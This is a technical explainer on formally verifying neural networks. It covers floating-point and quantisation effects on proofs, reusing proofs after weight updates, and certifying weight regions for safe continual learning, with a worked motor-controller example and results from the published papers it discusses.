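Ordinary rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function x/(1 + |x|), known as SoftSign, always increases with x. But in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A network built to be monotone may therefore be only approximately monotone when it runs on a chip.

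### Quantised networks

Quantisation changes the weights much more than ordinary rounding does. To save memory and energy, engineers store each weight as a small integer, often with 8 bits, which allows 256 different values. In the motor example, w = 2.13 is safe because y is then at most 4.195. If the chip stores weights in steps of 0.25, it rounds w to 2.25, and the output at x = 1 becomes 4.375, which is above the limit.

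The safest approach is to quantise the network first and then verify the quantised version. Engineers can also reuse parts of the original proof, as they can after any other update. A third option is to prove that the property holds whenever every weight is within half a quantisation step of its original value. Some methods use the same kind of interval to allow weights to change during learning.

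Tumlin and colleagues tested the third option on a digit classifier, perturbing one layer at a time. With errors the size of 8-bit rounding in one of the layers, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. NNV3 doesn't yet handle the integer arithmetic that many quantised chips use between layers, so the proof covers the stored weights but not the whole computation.

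### Making the proof fit the deployment

Szász and colleagues explain what a practically sound verifier would need, though they did not build one. If the deployed program always uses the same number format, rounding rules and order of summation, bound propagation that follows exactly those steps also bounds the deployed output. Engineers therefore have to fix the processor, library version and batch size, switch off any operations whose order can vary, and verify again if any of these changes. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

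If the order can't be fixed, engineers can add a margin that covers every order. The rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. In the original motor network this is less than a hundred-thousandth. In the sabotaged one, the sum that produces d has three terms whose absolute values add up to about 2^25, so the possible error is about 4. A verifier that allowed for this error would not have certified the network. The disadvantage is that the margins add up over the layers and make the final bounds looser.

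Another approach is to verify the program code, where the number format and the order of operations are explicit. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs that contain neural network code and have known answers. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11 per cent of the programs and incorrectly for 3 per cent, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The largest networks in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, so this approach is not ready even for most of the networks in the competition. The tools have improved over the years, though, and the programs are now official benchmarks in the annual software verification competition.

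### Testing the verifier itself

A wrong "proved" is hard to notice because nobody has a counterexample to show. The competition therefore includes SoundnessBench, whose makers hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. On its 60 questions, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so α,β-CROWN scored below Vibecheck despite settling 59 questions to Vibecheck's 53.

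Vibecheck finished second overall with no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its record is encouraging, but a tool loses points only for errors that the benchmarks expose.

The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may all be correct, but almost none of the questions has a known counterexample, so a faulty verifier could have achieved the same score. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and on the logic puzzles with known answers, it proved only one of the 50 true properties.

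Counterexamples need careful checking too. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that lay slightly outside the allowed set, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every input to meet the specification exactly and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property.

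Engineers can apply similar tests to their own verifier. They can give it questions with known answers, including some built from their own network, and compare its results with those of an independently written tool. ACT also runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether any neuron's value falls outside the computed bounds. A single such value proves that the bounds are wrong. If engineers run the samples on the deployed system, with its usual batch size, this check can also expose differences between the running network and the one in the proof.

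## Verifying again after an update by reusing the old proof

An update invalidates the old proof, but the verifier may be able to reuse much of the work behind it. Branch and bound spends most of its time searching for cases small enough for the bounds to decide. If the weights have changed only slightly, the same cases will often work for the new network, and the verifier only has to recompute their bounds.

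In the motor example, the certificate for w = 1 splits the inputs at x = −0.5. To the left of the split, h1 is zero, so w has no effect. To the right, the interval bound on y is 1.5w + 2.5.

| Weight w | Bound left of the split | Bound right of the split | Do the old cases prove y ≤ 4.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 3 | 4.15 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4.3 | No |

At w = 1.2 the true maximum is still 3, so the property holds even though the old cases no longer prove it. The verifier can split the right-hand case again at x = 0.25, which gives bounds of 3.4 and 3.55. The resulting three cases are enough to prove the property until w reaches about 1.63.

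Reusing cases in this way is sound because the cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and the verifier bounds each case again with the new weights. A badly chosen list of cases slows verification, but it can't cause the verifier to prove a false property.

Starting again is sometimes quicker than reusing the old proof. Linear bounds prove the property at w = 1.2 from scratch in a single pass, with an upper bound of 3. Reusing the old cases saves time only when a fresh proof would need many splits.

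### Keeping up with small learning steps

Wei and Liu wanted to repeat the proof at every step while a network learns. In their experiments, up to 99.4 per cent of the verification time went into computing output ranges for the many cases that splitting creates. They proposed three ways to avoid this work.

The first, branch management, keeps the list of cases until the bounds become much looser, then builds a new one. It also helps when the inputs shift. For example, if the motor's sensor range grows from [−1, 1] to [−1.2, 1], the right-hand case is unchanged, so its old result still holds.

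Perturbation tolerance means proving slightly more than necessary, so that small changes need no new bounds. To allow for changes in the weights, the verifier replaces each weight with an interval. In the motor example, every w from 0.9 to 1.1 gives a bound of at most 4.15, so after an update to w = 1.07 the system only has to check that 1.07 lies in the interval. To allow for changes in the inputs, the verifier can enlarge the input set in advance, or divide the slack in the old bound by the network's Lipschitz constant to find how far the inputs may move. With w = 1, the slack is 0.2 and the constant is 1, so the inputs may move by up to 0.2.

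Incremental computation starts from the first layer that changed. After an update to w, the verifier recomputes only the final sum.

Wei and Liu tested these ideas on a network that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. It had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the specification kept the predicted velocities and accelerations within a reasonable range. At each of 100 time steps, an ordinary gradient step changed the weights by at most about 0.0005. The verifier used 250 cases. The table shows the average time per check:

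| Reused from earlier checks | All layers learn | Only the last layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
| Cases | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| Cases and weight intervals | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Cases and unchanged layers | – | 0.47 s |
| All three | – | 0.12 s |

The paper's figure of "up to 100 times" comes from the last row, where the exact ratio is 94. That speed-up depends on very small updates that affect only the last layer. The cases also came from dividing the input set by its shape alone, so updates to the network never made them outdated. The speed-up was 27-fold when all layers learned and about tenfold for an image classifier. The gains shrank when Wei and Liu made the weights change faster.

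None of these checks proved the whole specification. Random sampling showed that the proved cases covered about 93 to 94 per cent of the input set, both with and without reuse. A system that had to prove every case before using the network's output would therefore have needed more time than the table shows.

### Reusing the splits on neurons

Dividing the input set works for a network with nine inputs but not for one that takes in the thousands of pixels in an image, so verifiers split on neurons instead. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN that stores these splits as a tree whose branches end in the final cases. The same tree can be applied to any network with the same layers and neurons, whatever its weights.

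IVAN also records how much each split tightened the bounds. Before it checks the new network, it removes splits that helped little. For each removed split, it keeps the branches below one half and applies them to both halves. If it has to split again, it prioritizes neurons whose splits worked well before. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations, reusing the whole tree needs five, and reusing the pruned tree needs three.

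When only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can calculate in advance how large a change the old tree will tolerate. The change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, must be at most

slack in the old bound / (‖c‖ · η),

where c contains the specification's coefficients and η is the greatest length the vector of last hidden neurons can have. In the motor example, the slack is 0.2, ‖c‖ is 1 and η is 3, so the limit is 0.067. This guarantees that the old cases will work up to w = 1.067. They actually work up to 1.133, but the formula also has to allow for changes to the weight on h2.

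The next table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same verifier without reuse. The first two columns of results are for networks whose weights Ugare and colleagues rounded to 16 or 8 bits. For the other three, they changed every weight at random by up to the stated percentage.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
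| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10 per cent, reuse made verification slower for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. The benefit depends on how hard the proof is. On one difficult image, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds, whereas easy proofs took slightly longer. For the ACAS Xu networks, where the splits were on the inputs, reuse sped up verification 9.5-fold at 16 bits and 3.1-fold at 8 bits.

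Ugare and colleagues did not test networks that had learned from new data. They consider even the 2 per cent random changes larger overall than the changes from typical fine-tuning, which suggests that IVAN would help after a short round of learning. A month of retraining could change the weights much more.

Their comparison is also weak evidence that reuse would speed up the fastest verifiers. The baseline for the image networks solved linear programs on ordinary processors, whereas α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor. Switching to a faster verifier could save more time than reusing an old tree. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes combining reuse with techniques designed for fresh proofs as an open question. Ugare and colleagues also tried another kind of reuse, giving a commercial mixed-integer solver its earlier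 solution as a starting point, but the speed-up was insignificant.

A verifier can also use the old tree to find failures sooner. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the old cases by how likely each is to contain a counterexample. A case ranks higher if its bound is further from proving the property and if it lies deeper in the tree, where the bounds are more accurate, so a failed bound is less likely to be a false alarm. The paper's tool, Olive, checks the highest-ranked cases first and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. On 1,445 problems involving pruned and quantised networks, Olive clearly beat IVAN when a counterexample existed and did about as well when the property held.

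### Learned conflicts are safe only for the same weights

A verifier can also store the conflicts it finds, which are combinations of neuron states in which no counterexample can exist. For w = 1, "h1 on" is a conflict, because y is then 2.5 for every x. A later search can skip any case that contains a known conflict without computing bounds for it.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved that this reuse is sound when the second question concerns the same network and is narrower than the first, meaning that it covers fewer inputs or counts fewer outputs as violations. For example, anything ruled out within a radius of 0.1 around an image is also ruled out within 0.05.

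The guarantee does not extend to new weights. At w = 2.2, the motor network has a counterexample at x = 1, where h1 is on. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this case and report the false property as proved. To use conflicts safely after an update, the verifier would have to recheck each one with the new weights, as it does with stored cases.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested their method only on new questions about unchanged networks. It found the largest robust radius around MNIST images 1.35 times faster. They also took 491 questions from a training run for a spacecraft's Lyapunov function and split a question's input region whenever the search ran out of time. Reusing conflicts made this 1.92 times faster. The function's network changed between training rounds, but each search reused conflicts only from the search of the larger region that had just been split.

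### Safe regions inside the network

In a deep network, a verifier can also reuse a proof about an intermediate layer. Once it has proved that every combination of values in some box at that layer leads to an allowed output, it can stop any later calculation there if the ranges at that layer fit inside the box. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced these boxes, called templates, to answer new questions about a single network faster.

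In the motor example with w = 1, the box with h1 from 0 to 1.5 and h2 from 0 to 2.7 is a template, since y is at most 4.2 everywhere in it. Suppose an engineer asks about inputs from −0.6 to 0.9. These inputs give h1 a range of 0 to 1.4 and h2 a range of 1.1 to 2.6. Both ranges fit inside the box, so the verifier can skip the last layer.

After an update, the template may no longer prove the property. At w = 1.1 the box allows outputs up to 4.35, so the verifier has to shrink the range of h2 to at most 2.55. The ranges for the engineer's question no longer fit in the smaller box, although a full calculation still proves the property, with a bound of 4.14. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes a tool called FANC that adjusts templates in this way, which is much quicker than building new ones.

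FANC proved the same properties as the underlying verifier, DeepZ, in less time. The median speed-up was 1.55 times on quantised networks and 1.48 times on pruned ones, with maxima of 4.1 and 2.8. Like IVAN, it has not been shown to work on networks that kept learning. The properties it was tested on also suited templates well. For example, to prove that no small patch can change an image's label, a verifier has to check every position of the patch, so hundreds of similar checks can share a few templates.

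### When templates save time

Checking whether ranges fit a template takes time, and the effort is wasted if they rarely do. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das and colleagues derive a formula for the speed-up:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here m is the number of templates, r the number of questions, L the number of layers, k the layer with the templates, and ρ the share of questions that fit a template. Creating one template takes λ times as long as answering one question from scratch, comparing a question with one template takes time η, and computing one layer takes time ν. The two positive terms after the 1 account for the time spent creating templates and comparing questions with them, and the last term accounts for the computation saved.

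Suppose a network has ten layers, the templates are at layer 2, and the two overheads add up to 0.1. If 60 per cent of questions fit, the saving is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and S is 1.61. If only 5 per cent fit, the saving is 0.04 and S is 0.94, so verification becomes slower. At least 12.5 per cent must fit to break even.

Real networks fall on both sides of this threshold. Das and colleagues asked 750,000 questions per network about images in which a few pixels could take any value. They placed templates at layers 2 and 3, as in earlier work. For an MNIST network with certified training against patches, 87 per cent of the questions fitted the templates, and verification ran at 1.91 times the speed of the plain verifier. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, 0.5 per cent fitted, and verification ran at 0.91 times the plain verifier's speed.

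Their tool FastCert first tries 200 sample questions per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses no templates. It raised the first network's speed-up to 2.10. For the second, 88.7 per cent of questions fitted the templates it found, but the speed-up was only 1.17, presumably because those templates were in later layers, where little computation remained to be saved. Across 48 combinations of network, verifier and question type, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed choice of layers. Its main practical benefit may be limiting slowdowns. Where templates didn't help, the fixed choice slowed verification by 10.1 per cent on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for FastCert.

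All these questions were about unchanged networks. After an update, the verifier would also have to adjust the templates, and the formula doesn't include that extra work.

### Does training for stability make proofs reusable?

A template has to contain the ranges of every question that uses it, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those questions is also unstable in the template. If ten questions each have five unstable neurons, with no overlap, the template has at least fifty, and its bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore counted jointly stable neurons, meaning neurons that are stable in at least a given share of the questions.

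The tested networks had seven layers of 200 neurons and were trained in six ways. Questions generally fitted a template more often after certified training (SABR, TAPS and two other methods) than after ordinary or adversarial training. Results also differed greatly between certified methods. At layer 2 on MNIST, about 80 per cent of questions fitted for TAPS, but fewer than 60 per cent for the network trained against patches. In the first layer, joint stability usually fell quickly as the required share of questions rose, but many neurons were still jointly stable with SABR and TAPS on MNIST.

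Joint stability is not enough for a question to fit a template. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks had many jointly stable neurons in early layers, but few questions fitted a template. A neuron that is always on can still have a range of 1 to 2 for one question and 5 to 6 for the next. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS out of the speed tests because the basic verifier could prove far fewer properties of networks trained with those methods.

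The study only indirectly supports adding a stability penalty to keep proofs valid after updates. None of the six methods used the RS loss, and a neuron that is stable across questions may not stay stable when the weights change. Still, a neuron with a wide margin should stay stable after small updates. In the motor example, the input to h2 ranges from 1 to 3, so its bias can fall by up to 1 before the neuron becomes unstable.

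The IVAN results show no clear evidence that robust training makes proof reuse more effective. At 16 bits, reuse gave the largest speed-up on the only image network with ordinary training, but that network also had a different architecture from the others. Stable neurons make a fresh proof quick, which leaves less time for reuse to save. For a system that keeps learning, faster fresh proofs are probably a more dependable benefit than savings from reuse, because they don't require the new network to resemble the old one.

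### When updates arrive faster than proofs

Reuse works best after small changes. Frequent updates usually keep the changes small, but they also leave little time for each proof. Even the shortest average proof time in Wei and Liu's experiments, 0.12 seconds, is too long for a controller that updates ten times a second.

Some steps can also take much longer than the average. Wei and Liu made each weight interval wide enough to cover five updates of the largest size. Building a new interval network takes about as long as a check without intervals (3.9 seconds), and the steps between rebuilds take almost no time. The average of 0.43 seconds therefore suggests one rebuild about every nine steps.

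Wei and Liu therefore propose building the next interval network in the background. If updates of the largest size arrive once a second, each interval lasts five seconds but is ready only after 3.9. That leaves 1.1 seconds of use, so a new build has to start every 1.1 seconds, and up to four run at once. With two such updates a second, the interval lasts only 2.5 seconds and is out of date before it is ready. More processors running separate builds wouldn't help. Engineers would have to speed up each build, slow down the learning or use wider intervals, which make the bounds looser.

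For periodic retraining, the number of specifications matters more. *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification* (Singh, 2022) says that experts typically write about 10,000 to 100,000 specifications for a safety-critical network. At 30 seconds each, proving 100,000 would take almost 35 days on one machine, which is too long for monthly releases. IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4 on image networks would cut this to about two weeks if the new weights were close enough to the old ones.

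### What to do when the proof fails

If the verifier returns "unknown" after reusing an old proof, the cases from that proof may not suit the updated network. Engineers can split those cases further or verify the network from scratch before they reject the update.

If verification finds a counterexample, engineers must repair the new network before it goes into service. Wei and Liu leave repair methods to future work. Engineers usually repair a network by training it further on the inputs it gets wrong, while preserving its accuracy on the original data.

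In the motor example, lowering w from 2.2 to 2.13 removes the counterexample at x = 1, where y was 4.3, and makes the property hold for every input. Subtracting 0.1 from every output would also fix the failure at x = 1, but it would lower the output at x = −0.5 from 2.5 to 2.4. If another specification required an output of at least 2.5 there, this repair would violate it. Engineers therefore have to verify every specification again after a repair, not just the one that failed.

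Loose bounds can make a repair more drastic than necessary. If engineers lowered w until the original two cases proved the property, they would stop at 1.13, or at 1.63 with the three cases from w = 1.2. Either repair would discard much of what the system learned. Splitting into more cases before the repair would allow a value closer to the true limit of about 2.13.

Another option is to accept only part of the update. In this example, moving 94 per cent of the way from w = 1 to w = 2.2 is safe. A safe fraction is easy to calculate when only the last layer learns and the limits on the output are linear. If hidden layers change too, a network halfway between two safe ones can be unsafe, so each partial update needs its own proof.

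Engineers can fall back on the last verified version while they repair the new network, unless the inputs are now outside the set that version's proof covers.

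## Certifying a set of weights before the updates come

Engineers who reuse an old proof still have to finish a new one after each update. They can avoid this by proving the property in advance for a whole region of weights. They can then use any learning method, whatever updates it produces. If an update moves the weights outside the region, the software projects them back to a nearby point inside.

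In the motor example, the two stored cases prove the limit of 4.2 for every w up to about 1.13. If a gradient step proposes w = 1.3, the software stores 1.13 instead, and nobody has to run a verifier. The size of the region depends on the bounds:

| How the verifier bounds y | Largest certified w |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals, no split | 0.8 |
| The two stored cases | 1.13 |
| Three cases | 1.63 |
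| Exact calculation | 2.13 |

Without a split, the region excludes the network's current weight, w = 1, so it is useless as a region for updates.

### What the region guarantees

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed this idea into a general method. They score a network with weights θ on an input x with correct answer y by a function φ(θ, x, y), where lower is better. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. A certified weight region, which they call a locally invariant domain, is a connected set T that contains the current weights and satisfies

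E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here E is the average over inputs from the old task, and δ is the highest error rate the engineers will accept. The condition therefore limits an average, whereas the motor's specification covers every input.

The condition does not depend on the new training data, so the guarantee holds for any data, including data supplied by an attacker. For the same reason, it does not show how well the system will learn the new task. A region that contains only the current weights meets the definition but allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify.

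Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so the search mostly uses boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. Projecting onto a box is easy because the software can clip each weight separately.

To check a box, they run IBP with intervals for the weights as well as the neurons. Suppose the weights of a layer have centre W and radius R, and the incoming neurons have centre c and radius r. Before adding the bias, the layer's output has

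- centre Wc
- radius |W|r + R|c| + Rr.

For w between 0.9 and 1.1 and h1 between 0 and 1.5, this gives w·h1 a centre of 0.75 and a radius of 0.9, so the range is −0.15 to 1.65. The upper end is exact, but the true lower end is 0. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

For a labelled example, the input is known exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the weights. If the correct class has the highest of the worst-case logits, defined as in certified training, every network in the box classifies that example correctly.

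### Growing the box

If α stands for the limits of all the intervals, the task is to make the box as large as possible while keeping the worst-case error at or below δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine both aims in a Lagrangian:

L(α, λ) = size of the box + λ·(δ − average worst-case error in the box).

The multiplier λ is a price for breaking the limit. The method updates λ and α in turn, with step sizes η_d and η_p:

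- λ ← max(0, λ − η_d·(δ − average worst-case error))
- α ← α + η_p·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to α.

(The paper prints both signs the other way round, which fits −L.) When the error is above δ, λ rises until the next steps shrink the box, and when it is below δ, λ falls and the box grows again. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search instead uses the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The search may end slightly outside the limit, so the method computes the final certificate separately, using real accuracy.

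The largest box isn't always the most useful. Suppose the motor network may also change the weight v on h2, which is now 1. The right-hand case then requires 1.5w + 2.5v ≤ 4.2. The largest box centred on the current weights lets w move by 0.067 and v by 0.04 in either direction. If the next task needs only a higher w, freezing v would be better because w could then rise by 0.133.

In the experiments, too, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search. Later steps mainly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the important weights stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop early, save boxes along the way and certify each one. During later learning, the software projects the proposed weights onto the closest saved box, or onto the one that gives the lowest loss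 on the current batch.

A few examples from the next task help even more. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20 per cent with an ordinary box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used examples from that task to find the weights it needed and froze the other 82.5 per cent. Average accuracy rose to 73 per cent, though it varied widely between runs. Without such examples, the best choice of frozen weights gave about 39 per cent.

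After each new task, the method computes a box for that task and intersects it with the earlier ones. In the motor example, suppose a second specification requires y to be at least 2.45 at x = 0, where y equals 0.5w + 2. This holds when w is at least 0.9, so both specifications hold for w from 0.9 to 1.13. The intersection contains the current weights if they meet the new task's requirement, but it may become too narrow for further learning.

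If engineers may keep some old data, they can compute a new box for all the tasks together, centred on the current weights. This can leave more room for weight updates than repeatedly intersecting the boxes would.

### The cost of a finite sample

As with average accuracy, engineers have to estimate the error rate from N samples. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary safety margin at confidence 1 − β:

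margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The worst-case error on the samples must therefore be at most 6.1 per cent to guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

A single margin covers every network in the box. For a fixed box, each sample has one worst-case score, which is at least as high as the score of any network in the box on that sample. If the average worst-case score is low enough, so is the error rate of every network in the box.

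This argument holds only if the samples were not used to choose the box. Suppose 20 candidate boxes all have a true worst-case error of 10 per cent, and engineers measure each on 1,000 samples. If the 20 measurements are independent, the lowest will typically be about 8.2 per cent by chance. A gradient search compares far more boxes and expands them until the samples only just pass. With only one sample, it could find an enormous box with no measured error.

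Engineers should therefore search with one set of samples and certify with another. If they save ten boxes and want all ten certificates to hold at once, they can use β/10 for each, which raises the margin to 5.1 points. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for data held out from training in their text, but the algorithm in their appendix uses the same data to train the network and to find the box. Certificates computed that way describe the sampled data and do not guarantee the error rate on future inputs.

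### Results, and which layers could move

The experiments split standard data sets into a sequence of tasks and compared the method with several others. Two of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF), give no guarantee. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF penalises changes in the network's outputs.

On MNIST, the tasks were five pairs of digits. The network had two small convolutional layers and a final dense layer, and all its weights could move within the box. When the network was given the pair an image came from, all the methods designed to limit forgetting stayed accurate on the old tasks. When it had to classify an image among all the digits seen so far, or as odd or even, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the others in both settings, and its guarantees were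 useful. Training it on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the first task, then updated only the classifier on top. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives at telling animals from other objects, though its guaranteed accuracy was below the accuracy the alternatives achieved in practice. Telling apart a growing set of classes remained very hard for every method.

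The hate-speech and multilingual tests used large language models only as fixed components that turned each text into a list of numbers. A single linear layer classified these lists, and only its weights could change. In the hate-speech test, the layer first learned from the Jigsaw data set and then adapted to each of five others. The box guaranteed that the layer kept substantial accuracy on Jigsaw, though this sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. In the multilingual sentiment test, accuracy with three of the language models was similar to that of an EWC baseline, and occasionally better.

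These results are useful for classifiers built on a frozen language model, but they don't show that a language model itself can change safely. The single layer also makes the mathematics much easier. Each class has its own weights, so the interval bounds on the logits are exact for one text. The average bound over many texts can still be pessimistic, because the worst weights differ from text to text.

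### InterContiNet, the earlier method

InterContiNet had already used boxes of weights for continual learning, the training of one network on a sequence of tasks. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, gave each weight a centre W and a radius ε. For the next task, the new centre is

W_new = W + tanh(μ)·ε,

where training adjusts μ. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new centre cannot leave the old interval. The new radius is at most the distance to the nearer end, so each box lies inside the previous one.

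Training first moves the centres to fit the new task. It then starts with the largest radii that fit and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. In one test on pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first task was 95.3 per cent. With the share set at 95 per cent, accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5 per cent during later training. A higher share would give a stronger guarantee but leave less room for new tasks.

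The table gives average accuracy over five tasks, in per cent. The three numbers are for a network that is told which task an image belongs to, one that answers the same two-way question in every task, and one that must choose among all ten classes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 97.0 / 76.9 / 18.9 | 67.3 / 70.3 / 11.8 |
| LwF | 97.0 / 82.8 / 49.4 | 93.0 / 77.0 / 13.9 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 / 77.8 / 40.7 | 72.6 / 69.5 / 19.1 |
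| All data at once | 99.7 / 99.0 / 98.5 | 93.1 / 90.5 / 82.7 |

InterContiNet does about as well as EWC or better and also gives a guarantee. But in the hardest setting, every method does far worse than a network trained on all the data at once.

The guarantee also has gaps. Wołczyk and colleagues compute it on the training set without correcting for sampling. They had to leave out batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales neurons using running averages, because nobody can bound those averages in advance.

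Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method looks for a large box, whereas InterContiNet stops at the first box that meets its threshold. Their method also lets the current weight lie off-centre in its interval. Suppose a weight's old interval is 0.9 to 1.1 and learning moves the weight to 1.08. InterContiNet's next interval, which is centred on the weight, can be at most 1.06 to 1.10, whereas an off-centre interval could still cover the whole range. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests, InterContiNet was slower and its intervals often collapsed. They tuned the InterContiNet versions themselves, so part of the difference may come from the settings.

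A successor, *HINT* (2024), trains a second network to generate the weight intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider the method not strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits how the second network's weights change.

### When engineers can list every critical state

A certificate that covers every relevant input has no sampling error. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) takes this approach for reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. It lists every state in which at least one action could lead directly to danger, then looks for a box of weights for which the network always chooses a safe action in those states.

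The method bounds the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has n safe actions and their total probability exceeds n/(n + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(n + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(n + 1), so the most likely action must be safe. The guarantee assumes that the deployed system always takes the most likely action.

In one test, a network had learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and then had to learn a lake with different holes. All three training methods in the table solved the new lake every time. The table shows what remained of their safety on the old one:

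| Training on the new lake | Safe critical states | Safe journeys |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers safety but not reaching the goal, which the certified network did in 90 per cent of runs on the old lake. On a larger, eight-by-eight lake, the restriction modestly reduced performance on the new task. Anisimov and colleagues' method also needs a finite list of states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings doesn't have.

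### Keeping the certificate during retraining

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store a range for every neuron instead of an interval for every weight. Each layer must map all values in the previous layer's ranges to values within its own ranges, and the last layer's ranges must imply the property. Engineers can therefore check the certificate one layer at a time after retraining.

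The method tries inexpensive steps before expensive ones:

1. It samples up to ten inputs from the input set of each property, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, a regulariser penalises neurons that leave their stored ranges on inputs covered by a property.
3. After training, it checks the stored ranges. If they no longer hold, it verifies the property again from scratch.
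4. If that fails too, it adjusts biases to bring the neurons back into range, which Pham and Sun call clipping. It may also widen the stored ranges as far as the property permits.

Suppose the motor's weight w rises to 1.3 and a verifier that uses plain intervals can no longer prove the limit. In the right-hand case, y now ranges from 1 to 4.45, while its stored range is 1 to 4. Raising the upper end to the permitted 4.2 isn't enough, because the bias would have to be both at least 0 and at most −0.25. Since the property imposes no lower limit, the method can also move the lower end to 0. Any bias between −1 and −0.25 then works, and Pham and Sun's rule picks the midpoint, −0.625. This certifies the limit again but lowers every output more than the proof required.

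Clipping can also fail to find a suitable bias, and the method then drops the certificate. It therefore doesn't guarantee in advance that a property will continue to hold. But every remaining certificate is valid, so engineers know which properties still hold.

Pham and Sun tested the method on four data sets. The Census task was to predict high incomes, and the property was that changing a person's gender must not change the prediction. For ACAS Xu, they retrained 42 networks with one property each.

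| Data set | Properties kept by ordinary retraining | With synthetic data only | With the full method | Accuracy with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 37 of 42 | 41 | 42 | 89.4% |
| MNIST | 0 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 33.0% |
| Census | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 | 82.6% |

The full method kept all 102 properties, but the synthetic examples alone kept 101. Only one of the 45 networks needed clipping, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent. The robustness radii were also small, at 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

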